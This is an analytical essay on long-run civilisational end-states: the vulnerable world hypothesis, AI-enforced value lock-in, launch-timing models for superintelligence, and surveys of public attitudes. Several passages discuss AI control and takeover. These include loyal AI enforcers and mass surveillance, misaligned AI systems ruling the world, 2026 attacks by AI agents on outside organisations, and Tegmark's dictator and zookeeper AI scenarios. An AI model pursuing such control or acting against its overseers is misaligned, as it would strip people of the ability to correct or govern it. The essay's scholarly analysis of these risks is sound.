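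The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

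Bostrom considers several remedies. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones could give more time to prepare. He thinks changing people's motives would help only a little. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because a single remaining person might be enough. The other options are much stronger policing within countries and much stronger international government. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and computers scan the recordings for signs of an attack.

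Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such a system. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The economic model and the urn imply different paths for the hazard rate. In the model, the rate changes smoothly and society adjusts at once. A black ball could raise it overnight to 10% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a decade is 37%. The model allows for bans, so a rich society could respond by sharply reducing x. But somebody has to be able to enforce the bans, and Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a world where nobody can. History gives little guidance about black balls, since nobody has drawn one yet.

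### A plateau

At a true technical ceiling, nobody can invent a new weapon or machine that would upset the existing order, so transition risk ends with the last invention. Survivors can also repair damage, since they know how to rebuild.

Existing technology would still be dangerous on a plateau. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, permanent survival depends on wealth growing without limit to pay for ever more safety. On a plateau, A stops growing, so the hazard would settle at a constant level above zero. The plateau might last a very long time, with even odds of lasting nearly 700,000 years at a hazard of one in a million a year, but it would eventually end unless people kept making it safer without getting richer.

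A plateau also removes one source of political peace, because without growth one group can gain only if another loses. If Friedman was right about stagnation, tolerance may decline. People could also mistake the limits of one technology for the limits of all technology. A society that had settled at the limits of silicon chips would be unprepared if a small group found something much better.

### A singleton and how it could lock in its values

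Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system. Because it has no rival, it faces no war between great powers and can restrain dangerous inventions everywhere. Its values are "locked in" if they never change.

Past empires aimed at permanence, and all of them failed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) traces such failures to four main causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it. The paper argues that AI able to do everything people can do, at least as well and as cheaply, could remove all four causes. It claims that it is technically feasible for an institution built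 on such AI to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but does not argue that anyone will do this.

Their first mechanism is exact copying. The Bible preserves its writers' words, but nobody can ask them about gene editing. An institution could instead store a digital mind that understood its founders' aims in detail, or even a copy of a founder's brain if that becomes possible. Whenever a difficult case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. The copy would not have aged or changed its views since the mind was stored.

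Stored data can become corrupted, so the second mechanism is error correction. The simplest kind keeps several copies and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with 11 copies, about one time in two billion. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added, while the storage needed grows only in proportion to their number. Keeping the copies on different continents, and eventually different planets, would protect them from local disasters.

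The third mechanism is enforcement without human helpers. An institution with loyal AI systems would not depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and it could watch everyone. In 2022, chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. Running one AI watcher all year would therefore have cost $87,600, close to American output per person. If the price fell tenfold per decade for two decades, which is within the range Finnveden and colleagues give for past progress, the cost would be about 1% of that output. The institution probably would not need to watch each person, though, because it would mainly need to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for space.

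### Where lock-in could fail

Majority voting works only when errors are independent. If eleven copies of the same mind all misunderstand a new situation in the same way, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. This matters because AI systems have to keep learning to be useful, and what they learn could change what they value.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards against drift. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested version, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and present the same case to several copies in different orders to see whether they still agree. If a line of argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could forbid them to think about it. As an extreme measure, it could protect its values by stopping all progress in philosophy and technology, so that no unfamiliar questions arose. But a civilisation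 that did this before it could travel to other stars could not outlast the Earth.

They also assume that developers can make AI loyal. An unrivalled institution could do this more easily than today's companies, because it can use slow and expensive methods and does not need the most capable systems. But nobody has yet done it reliably, as the attacks by AI systems on outside organisations in 2026 showed. If developers fail, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world, so failure would not bring back ordinary politics.

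Conflict between AI officials who interpret the founders' aims slightly differently could also weaken the state, so the paper favours a central source of rulings. But hackers might disable a centralised world through a single flaw that a more divided world would survive. This is the paper's main uncertainty about security.

A central government could not supervise distant colonies. An order to a colony 1,000 light-years away would take 1,000 years to arrive, and news of a rebellion would take as long to come back. Finnveden and colleagues reply that each expedition could carry the same values and agreed rules for settling differences. That is plausible if the values are stable from the start. But the centre could no longer correct mistakes, so the shared order would last only as long as every powerful colony kept to those values and rules on its own.

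The paper's most confident claim is that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since complete stagnation could achieve this. It also says that a society could more likely than not last trillions of years, unless that society meets aliens. Both claims are judgements about something nobody has tried. Competition is a problem mainly before lock-in, because the argument starts with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power.

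Lock-in could become likely even if few people want it, because a small annual chance accumulates. If the world had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a condition it cannot leave, the chance that it would have done so after 1,000 years is 63%. If AI packed decades of political change into a year, rulers might also want more stability than they do today just to survive for their own lifetimes.

### Hanson's case for continued competition

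Hanson expects competition to keep shaping the future, and thinks people should worry more about losing it than about living with it. He has argued that large software systems, firms and empires tend to decay. They accumulate parts that suited earlier conditions until changing one part breaks several others, and younger rivals then replace them. A world government would have no younger rivals, so its decay could bring down the whole world. More recently, he has applied a similar argument to culture. As the world's cultures merge, fewer are left to compete, and a harmful custom can spread everywhere before anyone notices the harm.

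On this view, competition makes a society stable by helping it recover from disturbances. When a firm fails, another takes its place and the economy recovers. Creative destruction might help societies recover from failed governments in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues could reply that AI systems need not decay if the institution keeps resetting them. But a reset restores the systems' old skills along with their old values, and those skills may not suit new conditions. An institution could avoid this problem by stopping all change, but that would also end the growth that produced the institution.

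Hanson's argument gives more reason to doubt that a singleton would govern well than that it would survive. A badly run government with overwhelming force and no rivals might last a very long time. Competition also preserves only the ability to survive, so if the groups that multiply fastest keep winning, their descendants may have no interest in democracy, art or happiness, except where these help them to multiply.

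### A balance among several powers

Several powers could keep one another in check if each could retaliate after an attack. The threat of retaliation has prevented a nuclear war between great powers for about eighty years, but that is far too short a record to show that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. Bostrom points out that this balance could end if a new technology gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, because even peaceful governments would then be under pressure to attack, for fear that the other side would.

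Unequal growth could also upset the balance. If two equal powers grow at 2% and 3% a year, the faster one is twice as large after about 70 years. At 20% and 30%, this takes less than nine years. A balance would therefore be hardest to maintain during an explosion and easier on a plateau, where neither side outgrows the other and no new weapons appear.

Rivals might make a balance of power permanent by building an AI system together and giving it enough force to uphold their agreement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest this because governments cannot bind their successors. If it worked, the agreement would in effect be a singleton, though its values would be a compromise.

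### Expansion into space

Settlements far apart are unlikely to perish together. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in ten billion, and the survivors could resettle the rest. The risk of losing every settlement would keep falling as their number grew, as permanent survival requires. Spreading out does not help against threats that can also spread between settlements, such as hostile AI or a war among the settlers.

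Expansion could also make a decision permanent without anyone intending it. Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in if many independent groups set out in different directions and can never coordinate again. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Hanson worked out what competition among such groups might lead to. Colonists who spend more of their resources on speed reach new territory first, so the frontier ends up occupied by those who care most about speed, and they may leave little behind. Growth in the settled region would slow as the region got larger, and usable energy would eventually run out.

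### Repeated crises and collapse

A civilisation could also go through crisis after crisis, each time finding the innovation it needed. This could be an end-state in a loose sense, because the pattern would last even though no single condition did. With a 1% chance of failure in each crisis, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is 37%. A hundred crises would take 5,000 years if they came every 50 years, but only 800 if they came every eight. To last indefinitely, the civilisation would have to get better at handling crises fast enough for the sum of the risks from all future crises to stay finite.

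Most collapses in history were local and temporary, because neighbours or later societies took over. A global collapse would be permanent if it killed everyone, and Bostrom's imagined world, where nuclear weapons are easy to make, shows how it could last even if some people survived. After cities had destroyed one another, the survivors would remember how to make the weapons, and could start another war as soon as they could again produce glass and electricity. Forgetting the method would not help for long, since physicists would rediscover it. The cycle would end only if people found a defence or established strong enough policing before the next war.

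### Who controls the final order

In 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, because no serious rival ideology remained. In *The End of History?*, Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar (2024) ask whether a singularity could end history in Fukuyama's sense. They doubt that the result would be liberal democracy, because China and several Gulf states have grown rich without it, and a superintelligent AI could create institutions nobody has thought of yet.

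The paper borrows a distinction from the sociologist Anthony Giddens between resources that give control over things and those that give control over people. A factory gives control over things, but a superintelligent AI would give both kinds of control. Even if developers made it do exactly what its owners wanted, the owners could use it to rule everyone else. The paper therefore describes a trade-off between two arrangements from the physicist Max Tegmark. A "benevolent dictator" AI would keep people safe but take away their control, while an "enslaved god" would obey people, who could then use it to oppress or destroy one another.

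The paper reprints Tegmark's ratings of 12 possible outcomes. Superintelligence exists in eight of them, but he rates people as safe without qualification in only two of those eight, the benevolent dictator and a "zookeeper" AI that keeps people as specimens, and people have no control in either. These ratings are one author's judgements, but they show how hard it is to combine safety with human control, even in hypothetical outcomes.

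Sharma and colleagues conclude that achieving a good outcome is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. This framing is helpful, but they do not propose a mechanism. Any such rules would also need an enforcer stronger than everyone who might want to break them, and would have to restrain that enforcer too.

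### The same measures secure a bad state

Error correction would preserve any stored values equally well, whether they are a bill of rights or a dictator's whims. Surveillance that stops a terrorist can also stop a reformer, and soldiers who never disobey will protect an elected government or fire on its voters, depending on their orders. In the survival formula, overthrow is a hazard whether the government is a democracy or a tyranny. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, and cutting that chance to 0.02% extends the average to 5,000 years.

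Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution that only a few accepted processes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change. This would be much better than fixing the institution's values, but it is difficult. Whoever runs the system that protects voting could use it to end voting. Voters could also choose to abolish elections. If the chance of that were 2% in each 30-year generation, elections would have only a 13% chance of surviving 3,000 years. Forbidding voters to abolish elections would lower that risk, but someone would have to decide which other choices to forbid.

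An institution could also become stable gradually, which would leave time to discover mistakes. It might first secure itself for a few decades, then for a few centuries, as it grew more certain of its values and better at controlling its AI systems. Each step could look like a modest precaution, and there might be no clear moment when change became impossible.

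## Whether the outcome would be desirable

To judge an end-state, people must decide whether life in it would be good, whether it is worth the risks of getting there, and whether they should give up the power to leave it. They can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, yet they seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay. Bostrom hopes for a similar destination but wants to get there much sooner. Someone else might share their hopes and still refuse to give any government or machine permanent control.

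### Kurzweil's hopes

In *The Singularity Is Near* and its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil argues that medicine is turning into an information technology and will improve exponentially, as computing has. AI would test drugs in simulation, and microscopic robots would eventually repair the body from the inside. Cheap solar power and automated manufacturing would make food, housing and energy abundant. People would become more intelligent along with the machines by connecting their brains to computers.

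Kurzweil's hope of much longer life depends on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Someone with 20 years left would still have at least 20 a year later. He expects the best-informed and most careful people to reach this point around 2030.

Between 1840 and 2000, life expectancy in the longest-lived country rose by about three months a year, a quarter of the required speed. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. AI might speed up these gains, but it would also have to shorten trials, since showing that a treatment slows ageing can take years.

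### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, delaying it would mean that many people now alive die who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

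His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit on x would be 33%.

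The 97% figure depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of 44%, or 72% if life after the launch is twice as good. The simple model also adds up years regardless of who gets them. By that count, killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years would be a slight improvement. Bostrom uses the model only as a starting point, and his later versions give less weight to extra years in lives that are already long.

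Waiting lets researchers make a launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model without discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows the results with m₀ at 2.5%.

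| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress leads to early and dangerous launches, because waiting achieves so little.

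These waits are probably too short even if only existing people count. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but overstates deaths in the near future. The actual rate is about 0.8% a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Using that rate, and letting it rise slowly as today's population ages, lowers the launch point in the second row from 19% to about 7%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is then about ten years instead of eight months.

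In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after human-level AI arrives, because researchers can then test the real system. In one scenario, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year for the five years before that point, then at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next twelve. The best pause before launch in this scenario is 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

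The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone young and comfortable. Including future people changes the best date far more. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who counts future people equally should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

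That omission is one reason the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's analysis reckless. He also objects that it counts people's well-being but largely ignores their other preferences, and that it never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Replying to similar criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it might be part of a more complex view. He added that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is reasonable, but it does not answer Haggstrom's objection about consent.

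One participant in that discussion doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future, and cited a 2019 paper by Stefan Schubert and colleagues. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of Americans in the main comparison group thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from none to 80%. But about three-quarters thought so when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future.

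### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should then keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is usually estimated to be worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption.

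How much richer people must get before the value of life reaches 10 depends on γ, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If AI were twice as dangerous, the value of life would already be too high today, and society should not use AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

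Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
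|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption adds little because well-being, which is 6 today in Jones's units, can never exceed 7. A one in seven chance of extinction would cancel that gain. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the gain anyway, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%. This limit is sensitive to γ, and the same formula gives about 17% when γ is 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

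Longer life raises the acceptable risk because extra years do not lose value as extra consumption does. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate justifies a 25% risk by itself. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen life, because more of the future is at stake. If AI does lengthen life, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. A figure as high as 91% is a reason to doubt the method, which adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live and treats a longer life as proportionally better.

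Jones acknowledges that his models leave out spending on safety and the option of waiting for the risk to fall. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many would consider extinction worse. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends his work by allowing society to pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing is best for some values of the inputs.

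These results also depend on who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. An AI developer who wants to live could therefore still take risks that would be wrong for the world as a whole.

### Would people have anything to do?

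Even if all the benefits arrived safely, people might have nothing useful left to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes two degrees of this problem. Under "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, study, furnish their homes and bring up children. Under "deep redundancy", most of these reasons disappear too, because whenever people do something for its result, they could get that result more easily another way. A drug gives the benefits of exercise, a brain implant supplies the knowledge, software chooses furniture its owner will like better, and a robot may be a better parent.

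Bostrom replies that a life can be good without being useful. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and appreciate art, nature and ideas more deeply. They could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer's aim is to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in would not help. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. If a mother wants her son to visit her, or a community wants its own members to keep up a ceremony, a robot cannot do it for them.

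Haggstrom suspects most readers would respond to these scenarios with "yuck". Evidence about life without work is mixed. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929, researchers found that villagers borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs, despite having more free time. But they were also poor. Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, and most kept working, though slightly less. Losing an income along with a job is clearly bad for people, but having a choice about work seems good for them. Neither group lived in a world where nobody's work was needed, so Bostrom's answer remains untested for people whose pride comes from being useful.

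### Would the people still be us?

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea that machines would replace people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, to whom people could hand over the future as parents do to their children. The main objection is that nobody knows whether such machines would have experiences. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If machines did have good lives, this objection would be much weaker, but how they came to replace people would still matter. People might choose over several centuries to have fewer children and leave more to machines. That is very different from machines killing them or taking what they need to live.

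Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers supports part of this hope. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that behave identically. The person keeps saying that colours look vivid. If her experience were fading, she would be wrong about her own mind even though her reasoning had not changed. Chalmers finds that implausible and concludes that her experience would probably remain.

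But his argument does not show that the result would be the same person. If a scanner made a digital copy of her without harming her, she and the copy would be two people, and she would gain nothing from its long life. Gradual replacement avoids this problem only if continuity is what makes someone the same person, and philosophers disagree about that. Medicine that keeps the existing body healthy raises neither problem.

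### The comparison with religion

Critics have long compared the singularity with religious ideas of salvation. Both include promises of a coming transformation, a being of superior intelligence, victory over death and a new world for those who live to see it. The science writer John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was a religious rather than scientific vision, and the religion scholar Robert Geraci described the parallels at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

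The resemblance does not show that the predictions are false. People prayed for deliverance from smallpox for centuries before vaccination ended it. Kurzweil also gives dates and mechanisms that others can check. A more useful form of the criticism is that hope distorts judgement. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, noticed that forecasters tended to expect digital immortality shortly before they would otherwise die. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a similar pattern in forecasts of human-level AI and did not find one. They found that more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon.

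Religious hope may do more harm when people decide whether to give up control, because someone who expects a perfect world has little reason to keep the power to leave it.

### Aiming for a state that people can still change

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill notes that many ideal societies philosophers and novelists have described since Plato now look dystopian. He expects our own designs to look just as bad to later generations. One response, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", is to stop designing ideal societies and fix the most urgent problems one at a time. This works well when people can correct their mistakes later, but less well when one of the next steps might be irreversible, because a society could solve each urgent problem sensibly and still end up in a condition it cannot reverse.

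MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that people should give more thought to what happens if humanity survives. He and Fin Moorhouse estimate the value of the future by multiplying two quantities. One is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. The other is how good the future would be if such a catastrophe were avoided, as a share of the best future people could achieve. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation would reach 10% of its potential, the future is worth 8% of the best possible one. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, but making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

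This matters only if a surviving civilisation would fall far short of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, think it probably would, because a society can go badly wrong in one respect while getting everything else right. It might be rich, free and peaceful but treat animals or conscious machines with great cruelty. They therefore suggest treating a future's value as the product of separate factors, not their sum. If a society reaches 90% of the best on each of ten factors, the product is about 35%. If one of those factors falls to 1%, the product is below 0.4%. A summary of their argument, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, compares a near-best future to an island. If the island is small, a ship is unlikely to reach it by chance but might do so if the crew knows where it is.

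*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product can never be negative. A future with vast numbers of suffering minds would be worse than an empty one, but the model scores it close to zero. This objection is sound, and it makes the quality of the future even more important and survival alone less clearly good.

It is also unclear why people should mind falling far short of an unimaginably good future. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse concedes that the percentages can mislead. Our world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value possible, yet it would not be barren or hollow. Whether the shortfall matters depends on one's view of value. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a future that uses the galaxy's resources poorly loses almost all the value it could have had. But an ordinary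 good society might come close to the maximum if value has a ceiling, as well-being does in Jones's model.

MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia". *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes this as a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. It would presumably need a low risk of catastrophe, many moral views still in competition, and no group able to decide for everyone else. People who disagree about the best society could all support it, because each could still hope to persuade the others.

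The same summary reports that MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his approach, since it is unclear how much anyone can do now to improve the distant future. Keeping options open also has drawbacks. If the delay held back medicine, some people would die in the meantime so that others could choose later. Some options are also better closed. Few people think a society is worse off for making slavery hard to restore. Keeping everyone free to choose may also require someone strong enough to stop a group that wants to lock in its own values. MacAskill's proposal therefore still requires a judgement about which choices to protect, though a smaller one than deciding what the final society should look like.

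### What people say they want

Most people in the available surveys do not want developers to build superintelligence as fast as they can. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% all oppose the current path, but they include people who may well want the final state as well as people who reject it altogether.

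British opinion looked similar in January 2025. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for the campaign group Control AI, and 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI.

Gallup, which does not campaign on the issue, polled 3,128 American adults in spring 2025. It asked them to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention superintelligence, so the answers show support for caution but not for a ban.

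None of these surveys asked people to weigh the risk of extinction against a much longer life. The closest evidence is a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 2,012 Americans about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. In that survey, 38% would want the treatment for themselves and 56% would not, although 68% thought most other people would want it. Many respondents may have imagined extra decades of frailty, but their answers are still evidence against assuming that everyone wants to live 1,400 years.

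Americans are also unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 34% in the median country. American and British polls are therefore weak evidence about the worldwide majority whose consent Haggstrom wants. All of these surveys predate the 2026 attacks by AI agents on outside organisations. The American votes on data centres came afterwards, but a voter could oppose a data centre because of its noise and still want AI to cure cancer.
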